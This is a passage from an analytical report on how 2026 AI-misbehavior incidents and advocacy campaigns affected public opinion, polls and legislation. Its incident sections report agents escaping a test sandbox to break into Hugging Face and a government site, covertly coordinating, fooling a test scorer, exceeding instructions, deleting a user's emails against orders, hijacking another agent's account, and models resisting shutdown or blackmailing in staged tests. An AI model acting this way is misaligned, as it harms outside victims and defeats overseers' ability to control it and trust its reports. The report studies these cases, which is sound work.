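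In September 2026 ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, cited the attack in an article asking governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* says that a "swarm of rogue OpenAI agents" hacked its way out of containment and into another company. Miotti said ControlAI had shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, and he welcomed a British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced on September 8 with cross-party support.

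Neither proposal would have stopped the attack. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities", and OpenAI's agents fell far short of that. Miotti cites the attack to argue that developers who cannot contain today's agents should not build much stronger ones. People can accept his account of the attack and still reject that conclusion, for example if they think better sandboxes and monitoring would be enough.

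Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal fits the facts of the attack better. He wants the law to require developers to post information about their training runs in a public database in real time. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and outsiders who could see such activity might have asked about it sooner. The proposal would also expose trade secrets, so companies would very likely oppose it.

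### Irreplaceable's campaign for a halt

The website of Irreplaceable, an American group launched in August 2026, opens with jobs, children's safety and electricity bills. The group asks for "a say" in how AI gets used, "a stake" in the economy it produces and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that threaten humanity. It says executives have admitted that they are building a doomsday machine, but its main appeal does not feature agents that break into computers.

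Irreplaceable's strategy explains this choice. *Our Plan* starts from the view that people are already angry about data centers, layoffs and what AI is doing to their children. The group wants to organize those people in 2026, form a coalition with unions and other movements in 2027 and press candidates in 2028. It hopes for binding federal rules by January 1, 2030. This strategy does not require the public to understand sandboxes or to have heard of Hugging Face.

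In early December 2026 the group started a campaign, with a budget of at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the group modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Phil Aroneanu, the group's executive director, said a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. He expected the resistance to break "dramatically" once it started to give way.

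The nuclear freeze movement is an ambitious model with a mixed record. It drew enormous crowds, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution supporting a freeze, but Congress never enacted a freeze. The movement may still have made arms control more attractive to politicians. If Irreplaceable has a similar effect, laws requiring audits and incident reports could become easier to pass because they look moderate next to a halt.

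By early December it was too soon to measure any result. Nat Purser, who works on policy for a group that supports mandatory audits, told AP she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year before. She attributed this to a more engaged public and pressure from state laws, and did not single out any campaign.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, the letter asks the US government to lead in building an international regulator that would deliberately slow AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Miotti quotes him as warning that people working on superintelligence think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends.

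On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking his own industry to slow down. He promised to give independent auditors the same access to Anthropic's systems that its employees have, and asked competitors to do the same. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) notes that Sam Altman agreed within an hour and that Elon Musk, a longtime rival of both men, wrote "Dario is right".

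The incidents seem to have influenced some of the insiders who then helped change other people's minds. The journalist Stephen Witt wrote in *The New York Times* on September 11 that AI systems were breaking out of their containers, colluding and covering their tracks. He said such events had convinced him, and many people in the industry, that the world needed a pause. If he is right, some of the expert opinion politicians heard in September was a reaction to what agents had done that summer.

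Miotti gives more credit to the insiders, but he overstates Coxon's influence. He writes that Coxon's warning "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up", and mentions the rogue agents mainly as background. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had already cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced their bill in July. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on September 3, more than a week before Amodei's essay and apparently before Coxon resigned.

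By November some politicians were appealing to insiders without mentioning any incident. That month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI. He was responding to an unverified claim that a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem. His warning was about how capable models had become, not about a model disobeying anyone. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak up before Congress acted, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

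Sanders made the same kind of argument in the Senate on December 2. Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026) reports that he urged lawmakers to take seriously the warnings of researchers and technology executives. It is easier for a politician to quote AI's builders saying they are afraid than to explain the agents' attack on Hugging Face's servers, which requires getting the details right and answering people who blame the sandbox.

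The most prominent insiders run the companies they want governments to regulate, which weakens their authority but not the evidence from the incidents. Vice President JD Vance called companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse, and President Trump spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Rules that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford might well keep out smaller competitors. The suspicion of self-interest is harder to apply to Coxon, who had left, and doesn't apply to Hugging Face, which was the victim.

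The incidents and the insiders probably persuaded people of different things. The attack gave lawmakers a reason to demand shutdown controls and reports. Calls for a pause or a ban depend much more on expert predictions about systems nobody has built, and no incident so far could show that those predictions are correct.

### The case against such campaigns

The TaskRabbit story gives critics a good example of exaggeration, since a legislative committee was still getting it wrong more than two years after the test. Errors like this give opponents an easy reply. David Sacks's best point against the blackmail study was the number of prompts the researchers had tried, which many retellings had left out. People who learn such a detail from a critic may start to doubt the parts that were true.

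Some officials who take the danger seriously distance themselves from dramatic accounts of it. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, listed AI systems that escape human control as a possible future threat. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes him as adding that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and would choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scaremongering".

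Campaigners can reply that they did not hide the caveats. Hobbhahn explained his to the BBC in the week of the summit, and the Alignment Research Center published its record in full. Some who cite the TaskRabbit test argue that the researcher's hint doesn't matter, because it was about asking for help and GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that models lie in pursuit of goals, but not of the claim that GPT-4 hired a worker by itself. Campaigners also need staged tests less than they did in 2023, since two companies and a team of outside investigators have described the attack on Hugging Face.

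Another objection is that frightening stories advertise the product. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argued in a social media thread that airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is risky, but AI companies benefit from an "aura of omnipotence". In his view, predictions of doom encourage people to be in awe of the companies and to trust them for protection. He also praised the idea of safety checks for AI systems like those for new medicines, so he objected to the message more than to regulation.

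His argument works better against executives than against Irreplaceable or ControlAI, whose proposals would stop companies from building their most valuable future products. Some of the industry's allies evidently see such campaigns as a threat, since they would have little reason to ridicule talk of doom if they thought it only helped the industry. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked a political fund with ties to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to several accounts that mocked its opponents. They include "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI skeptic who argued with it and began posting about AI on the same day.

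Campaigners for a halt face similar questions about who is behind them. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered student organizers $2,000 a week to help arrange walkouts at more than 100 colleges, and that its public pages named no donors. One of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, which has received funding from effective altruists, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. A skeptic called the campaign astroturfing, meaning paid activity presented as a popular movement.

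Unions and environmental groups commonly pay organizers, and several of Irreplaceable's founders came from climate campaigns. The group's secrecy about its donors is a fairer complaint, especially since it accuses technology executives of writing the rules among themselves. Supporters who joined because of their electricity bills may also want to know how much of the group's effort will go toward preventing human extinction.

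### Do warnings about catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and job losses have complained that talk of runaway AI distracts people from harms that are already happening. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in 2025 in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

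The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. This is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to individual opinion. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where a committee that spends a month on kill switches has less time for surveillance or jobs.

The experiment also supports Irreplaceable's decision to lead with bills and children, since most people already worry about them. It is less useful to campaigners who use examples of AI misbehavior, because it tested headlines about risk rather than transcripts in which a model lies. To find out whether the TaskRabbit story persuades people, researchers would need to show one group Harari's version and another a version that includes the researcher's hint, then compare both with people who had not read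 the story. Telling the first group about the hint afterward would show how much learning of the omission reduced their trust.

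## What opinion polls show, 2023 to 2026

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were worried about AI, distrusted the people who run AI companies and wanted stricter rules. But majorities had held similar views in 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The polls are good evidence that people worry about AI, but they only weakly support the claim that any particular incident made them worry. Pollsters do not seem to have asked people how they understood the attack.

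### The polls of September and October 2026

Several national polls that autumn asked about the pace of AI development. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow development, and very few wanted to stop it completely. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

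Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options: 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes a larger Reuters/Ipsos poll about regulation and several kinds of harm.

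| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults, margin of error ±2.5 points |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to September 20 | 1,277 adults, ±3 points |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | Adults nationwide |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to October 5 | 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, ±2 points |
| AP-NORC | October | Adults nationwide |

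### Four separate worries

People who say they are worried about AI may be thinking of an AI system misbehaving on its own, but they may instead be thinking of people misusing AI, of AI companies, or of their jobs and electricity bills.

Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Of those polled, 52% chose human use and 33% chose autonomous agents. People who were very worried about both still had to pick one, so the share of Americans who fear agents may be higher than 33%. CBS News reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others.

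The wording of a poll question can change how many people appear to fear AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked how high the risk of human extinction was, and 33% called it high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but still worries about it would be counted in the 73% but not in the 33%.

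Distrust of the companies is also widespread. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, CBS News (2026) had reported that large majorities thought these companies were promoting AI to gain power for themselves and to replace workers. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the big AI companies. But distrust does not predict how someone will interpret an incident. A person who thinks AI executives are reckless might take an agent's break-in as a warning, while a person who thinks they are dishonest might suspect a publicity stunt.

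Fears about work are even more common. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers and 60% for illegal immigration. The fear was already widespread in June, before the attack, when Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% of respondents were afraid AI could cost them or someone in their household a job.

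People oppose data centers for many reasons that have little to do with how AI systems behave. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed building data centers in their communities. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned damage to the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

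Some questions ask about loss of control and misuse together, so the answers can't be separated. On September 25, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked people in Britain about companies' ability to "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". Someone who trusted the companies to prevent one but not the other had no good way to answer.

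In the ABC poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. The hacking question comes closest to describing what happened to Hugging Face, but here too some people may have been thinking of human hackers with AI tools.

### Before and after the incidents

Reuters/Ipsos polled 4,415 adults between May 9 and May 15, 2023, three months after the Sydney episode, and 61% said AI threatens humanity's future (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). Twenty-two percent disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to a copy of the full story at Raw Story.

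We would need an earlier answer to the same question to credit Sydney with any of that 61%. Even then, Sydney's effect would be hard to separate from those of GPT-4's release and the letter calling for a pause, which both came in the three months between Sydney and the poll. Some of the concern may also be older than chatbots, since many people had probably seen films about murderous robots.

A second poll that summer found even stronger support for caution. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters between July 18 and 21, 2023, for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a careful approach to AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The poll also found that 82% thought tech executives could not be trusted to regulate AI and 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

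By August 2025, the blackmail and shutdown tests had been in the news and Replit's agent had deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Ipsos polled 4,446 adults that month, a year before the Hugging Face attack. Its report, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), found that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The question did not specify whether the AI systems would be disobeying anyone.

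The most useful comparison with that August 2025 poll is the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, in which 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters described this as roughly the same share as in August 2025. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, one had broken into an Australian government website, and leading AI executives had called for slower development. The samples were large enough that a change of more than about three points would probably have been visible.

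The same two polls did show a change on another subject, with opposition to letting AI choose the targets of military strikes rising from 49% to 57%. It is therefore hard to argue that the 2026 incidents persuaded many more Americans that AI could escape control. The incidents may have made already worried people more worried, but a single combined percentage would not show that.

Other polls also show little movement. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and called this "little changed" since March. Its spring poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), had already found that views of AI were souring. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% thought so in May, compared with AP-NORC's 64% in October. The pollsters probably asked the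 question differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that worry fell, but there is no sign that it jumped.

That answer may partly reflect concern about the pace of change in general, rather than AI specifically. In Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, 66% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, but 80% thought the world in general was changing too fast.

### A rise of three points

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The three-point rise does not by itself show that the summer's events, including the Hugging Face attack, changed opinion.

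Chance is the first difficulty. Even a well-run poll will differ somewhat from the whole population because of who happened to be in it. The September poll's margin of error was three points either way. If the August poll had a similar margin, the margin for the change between them is larger than for either one:

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Even if opinion had not changed, two polls like these would differ by three points or more about one time in six. Rounding adds uncertainty, since the unrounded figures behind 36% and 39% could differ by anything from just over two points to almost four.

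The timing of the polls is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Both polls came after July 21, when OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the attack, so the August figure would already include any immediate shock. Measuring that shock would require comparing polls from shortly before and shortly after July 21.

If the rise was real, several events between the two polls could help explain it. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, executives asked for a slowdown, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence. Candidates were also arguing about data centers ahead of the midterm elections. In the September poll, 69% of people had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Hugging Face attack might also have contributed, both directly and by alarming the insiders who then spoke out, but we can't work out how much from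 the two percentages.

A rise from 36% to 39% would also be a fairly mild change in opinion. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), most Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive. If this is the same question, people who changed their answer may only have moved from "mixed" to "negative". Several more months of increases would be better evidence of a trend, but its cause would still be unknown.

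### The question pollsters missed

No pollster appears to have asked whether people had heard of the Hugging Face attack, or whether they saw it as a warning, an engineering fault or publicity. Quinnipiac referred to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" when introducing its September results, but that was its own description of the news, not a poll finding. The Reuters/Ipsos question about following the news concerned companies' calls for a slowdown.

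This makes it impossible to say whether most people saw the agents' own conduct as the problem, the first of the five questions about the attack. Journalists, lawmakers and security engineers recorded their views, but they follow the subject closely and may not be typical. Someone could be very worried about AI without having heard of Hugging Face, or know the story well and think that OpenAI simply built a bad sandbox.

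A better approach would be to let people explain their answers, as the survey about data centers did. This allowed the researchers to tell complaints about water and noise from distrust of AI. A pollster could ask people what, if anything, they had heard about AI agents breaking into a company, and what they thought had caused it. If the pollster had also interviewed the same people before the news broke, their answers would show whether anyone had changed their mind.

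### Wanting rules and voting for them

Almost all Americans support AI regulation when the question is general. In 2025, Gallup found that 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Support was much lower when Gallup asked who should write them. 54% said the US government should make rules for companies developing AI, and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set. Legislators can learn very little from the 97% figure, because it includes both people who want rules for frontier AI and people who want the industry to govern itself.

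Questions that mention a trade-off are more informative. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters in June preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered, and that a federal override of state AI laws was the least popular proposal it tested. The institute campaigns for AI safety and chose the alternatives, so its results deserve some caution, but they are consistent with Quinnipiac's.

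Competition with China makes the answers harder to interpret. In September, 73% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. CBS News found the same week that most Americans thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Many people evidently want both, so politicians on either side can cite a poll that supports their position.

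People who want a rule also won't necessarily vote for the candidate who promises it. The exit polls from November 3 are the best evidence on this. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But it lists the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' top concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue".

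Other accounts of the NBC result describe the question differently. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor. The law firm Crowell & Moring used this version two weeks after the election in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which concluded that concerns about AI had played a "seminal role".

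If NBC did ask about both together, the 56% includes voters angry about noisy data centers and voters who feared rogue agents, in unknown proportions. The August survey suggests that noise, water and bills mattered more. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good also tend to oppose local data centers, so voters connect the two subjects. But the harm they expect could be lost jobs, so it would be a mistake to treat the 56% as support for shutdown controls.

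Earlier polls also put AI below more familiar concerns. In a Marquette poll cited by The Free Press Journal, Wisconsin voters ranked data centers below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Reuters reported in 2023 that 61% saw AI as a threat to humanity, while 82% were worried about a recession.

### Differences between the parties

Majorities of both parties want stricter regulation of AI, but Democrats are now more worried on most questions.

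| View in October 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Support stricter government regulation of AI (Reuters/Ipsos) | 80% | 61% |
| Support limits on building data centers (Reuters/Ipsos) | 69% | 43% |
| Think AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About three-quarters | About half |
| Think AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 63% | 47% |
| See a high risk of human extinction from AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 40% | 24% |

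Small gaps between parties are often due to chance, because each party makes up only part of a poll's sample. For a May 2026 poll of 1,271 people, Ipsos (2026) gave margins of error of 5.0 points for Republicans and 5.5 for Democrats. By the same method as before, a gap between the parties in that poll would have to exceed about seven points before we could be fairly confident it was real. All the gaps in the table are at least twice that size.

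Republicans appeared to be the more worried party in 2023. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 70% of Donald Trump's voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. The question differed from those in the table, so the comparison is rough. One plausible explanation for the reversal is that people take cues from their party's leaders. A Democrat was president in 2023, while by October 2026 Trump was defending data centers and calling warnings about AI a hoax. If so, opinion can shift because of who is in power, which is another reason to be careful about attributing a shift to an AI incident.

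The party gap also depends on the question. In June, the AI Policy Institute found negligible differences between the parties on whether the most powerful systems should be built only if people can shut them down, and in September CBS News found that views of AI did not closely follow party. Even in October, a third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI.

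## Why some evidence is believed and some is explained away

Pollsters did not ask people how they understood particular incidents, so we have to compare how journalists, specialists and politicians reacted in order to see why some reports of misbehavior were taken seriously and others were not. The "main reading" in the table is a judgment of which view prevailed among them.

| Case | How it arose | Setting | Who disclosed it | Outsider harmed? | Did anyone repeat or check it? | Main reading | Political result |
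|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 2023 | Partly provoked, partly spontaneous | Public preview | Users and reporters | No | Several users got similar replies | Microsoft had rushed | No traceable law |
| Blackmail test, 2025 | Elicited | Staged test | Anthropic | No | Anthropic repeated it on 16 models | Disputed: a warning or a contrivance | Legislators cited it in Congress and California |
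| Shutdown tests, 2025 | Elicited | Staged test | Palisade | No | Google DeepMind repeated it with changes | Disputed: resistance or unclear instructions | None found |
| Replit, 2025 | Spontaneous | Product | The customer | No, only the customer | No | Product fault | None found |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Often impossible to tell | Public website | Users with screenshots | Not by the agents' posts | Outsiders exposed several fakes | Hype | None found |
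| Hugging Face, 2026 | Spontaneous | Internal test | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes | Outside investigators checked part of it | Divided: a warning or a bad sandbox | US lawmakers cited it for bills that had not passed |
| Medicare, 2026 | Spontaneous | Internal test | OpenAI, then the government | Yes, slightly | No outsider has published a check | OpenAI reported it too late | Australia announced a regulator |

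### Tests and events

A staged test produces a rate that other people can check. Google DeepMind could repeat Palisade's shutdown scenario with different wording, which is probably why the argument over those tests made progress.

Critics can always say that researchers produced the result of a staged test by choosing the scenario. Repeating the test doesn't answer this objection, because it shows only that the scenario reliably leads to the behavior, not that ordinary use does.

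Critics cannot dismiss a real break-in as staged, and the victim can confirm that it happened. But it happens once, and the conditions that allowed it soon disappear because engineers close the gap first. A real break-in is also easy to blame on configuration. An agent that escapes a sandbox must have used some fault in it, so people can blame that fault regardless of why the agent was looking for one.

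Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reported on August 4 that experts attributed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), cybersecurity researchers said the companies could do more to secure the sandboxes, since they remove some guardrails for these tests. Four weeks later, after OpenAI and the outside investigators had published their reports, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. It reported that researchers believed better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

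Specialists can also classify the same event very differently. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies Anthropic's three break-ins as a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD says such entries do not represent its official views. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the same break-ins, together with those at Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute, as signs of possible loss of control. It lists deception and scheming among the behaviors involved and places the incidents at Level 2 of its own risk scale.

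### Between elicited and spontaneous

In several cases, people set up only part of what happened. Kevin Roose provoked some of what Sydney wrote, but not its repeated return to the subject of love. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began in a test of hacking ability with the safeguards off, but the company had no part in the test.

The incidents at the AI Security Institute are the hardest to classify. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says the institute documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters and misconfigured some prompts, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live.

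Human error may not fully explain this, because in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended.

In one respect this makes the institute's incidents better evidence than the more famous attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents in that attack had impossible tasks, so they had to cheat or fail. An agent that exceeds its instructions when it could have done the task honestly has less of an excuse. Asking whether the agent had an honest option, and whether anyone had forbidden what it did, is more informative than asking only whether the behavior was elicited.

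### What mattered more than the label

Whether the behavior was spontaneous or elicited did not reliably predict how people responded. The Replit deletion was spontaneous and had no political result that we know of, while legislators on both sides of the country cited the elicited blackmail test.

Most spontaneous misbehavior attracts even less attention than the Replit deletion. The incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected include an agent that bulk-deleted a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop, and another that lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. A coding agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and recreated an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. None of these incidents became a standard example in the debate over rules for frontier AI.

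Having a victim outside the test seems to have mattered more. The two cases with the largest political response, Hugging Face and Medicare, are the two in which agents broke into the computers of organizations that had not agreed to use the agents. The amount of damage mattered less. Another incident in the collection destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work, yet it drew a smaller political response. The Medicare agent did almost no damage, but its victim was a government, which could respond with legislation.

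People were also more likely to believe the evidence when they could blame a frontier developer. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI had built the model, run the test and failed to notice what was happening. No frontier developer was clearly at fault in the Replit or Moltbook cases.

Timing probably mattered too. Anthropic's break-ins involved a frontier developer and outside victims, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected them to intensify the debate about AI and security. Yet no bill seems to be based mainly on them. US lawmakers had already been citing the OpenAI attack for a week when Anthropic disclosed them. A second incident of the same kind may strengthen an argument even if it is rarely cited as the reason for acting.

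### When a company reports its own failure

People tend to believe speakers who argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had participants read arguments about the powers of prosecutors, some attributed to a prosecutor and some to a convicted criminal. Both speakers were more persuasive when they argued for a position that would hurt them.

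An AI company that admits its agents broke into another company may benefit, because the admission can advertise its models. Anthropic said its systems had hacked three companies undetected, which suggests that its monitoring was poor but also that its models are good at hacking.

Selective disclosure is a less obvious problem than exaggeration, because a company can describe each incident honestly and still choose which ones to describe. In *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, Parekh (2026) relays an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior. Most may turn out to be trivial, but the public has read about perhaps a dozen.

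First accounts are also incomplete. OpenAI's statement of July 21 did not reveal how much its agents had been communicating and working together. In mid-August, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described the extent of their cooperation as one of several details that had emerged since. People who had already decided the incident was about one badly built sandbox had little reason to read the update.

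Independent investigators can correct such an account, as Wijk and colleagues did when they found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's scorer. But their independence was limited. OpenAI could redact non-public information and also commented on their draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. To their credit, they disclosed this. Critics of the arrangement still want outsiders to have the same access and editorial freedom as American air-accident investigators, by law if necessary.

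METR, where two of the three investigators work, has proposed going further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out what it would like outsiders to be able to do after a serious incident:

- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations
- read complete transcripts and interview staff
- search the training data for earlier examples of the same conduct
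- retrain a model without parts of that data to see what changes

METR concedes that this could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

Rebuilding the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and changing one at a time would remove much of the trade-off between tests and real events. Investigators could, for instance, replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones or take away the message board. Critics could not say that the investigators had invented the behavior, because it had already happened. OpenAI did a small version of this when it measured how much Codex's instructions reduced attacks on forbidden systems, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the result.

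### Motives, near misses and false alarms

Psychologists studied how people judge machines and warnings well before these incidents. Their experiments mostly concern robots, storms and other hazards, so they can suggest explanations for public reactions to AI misbehavior but not confirm them.

People readily see intent in machines. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer gave participants stories in which a robot or a human deceived someone. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot meant to deceive and had lied as they were to say so of the human, and they blamed the two to a similar degree. If people react to real systems in the same way, they will see a motive in a transcript where a model lies, even when researchers are careful not to claim one.

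That makes such evidence vivid but easy to attack. Bordoloi (2026), in *Research finds AI 'scheming' is increasing*, summed up his view in the line "No AI is scheming, cheating or lying, but a lot of their creators are". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the behavior of the agents in the UK tests has roots in an older problem in machine learning. Both address why systems act as they do, which does not settle whether the behavior is a problem for the operator.

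A second line of research concerns near misses, and every warning shot is a near miss of some kind. In 2012 Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported experiments on hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions if they saw it as one that had almost happened.

This may help explain a disagreement between pessimists, who expect repeated AI incidents to lose their effect, and political scientists, who find that repeated events can build pressure. Both could be right, depending on how people see each event. OpenAI's quick shutdown of its agents on July 19 makes the story sound like a disaster that safeguards prevented. If people also hear that the attack had already faded by then, for reasons nobody fully understands, it sounds much more like a disaster that almost happened.

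False alarms are a different problem. In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States and found that they killed and injured more people where more of the recent warnings had been false. Among the AI cases, Moltbook was probably the closest to a false alarm, since several of its most frightening posts were fake. The blackmail test was not a false alarm, because the model did what Anthropic said it did. But someone who heard that an AI had blackmailed an engineer, and later learned that the engineer was fictional, might well remember it as one.

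### Counting incidents

Systematic counts could in principle settle whether misbehavior is rare. In practice each one depends on how people collect the reports.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the reliability of their scoring of posts from X by having two experts rate 52 posts on a ten-point scale. The experts' agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers then compared nine language models with the experts' joint scores and chose Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.77. The check is respectable, although the sample is small. Skeptics may also notice that Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes the system accused in the incidents it scored.

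The larger problem is that a count of this kind combines three quantities:

reported incidents = tasks given to AI systems × share with misbehavior × share that someone reports

If people gave agents three times as much work in March as in October, and were 1.6 times as likely to post about a problem, the count would rise almost fivefold with no change in how the agents behaved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept this, and point out that several new agents came out during those months and that only the developers have the data to calculate a true rate.

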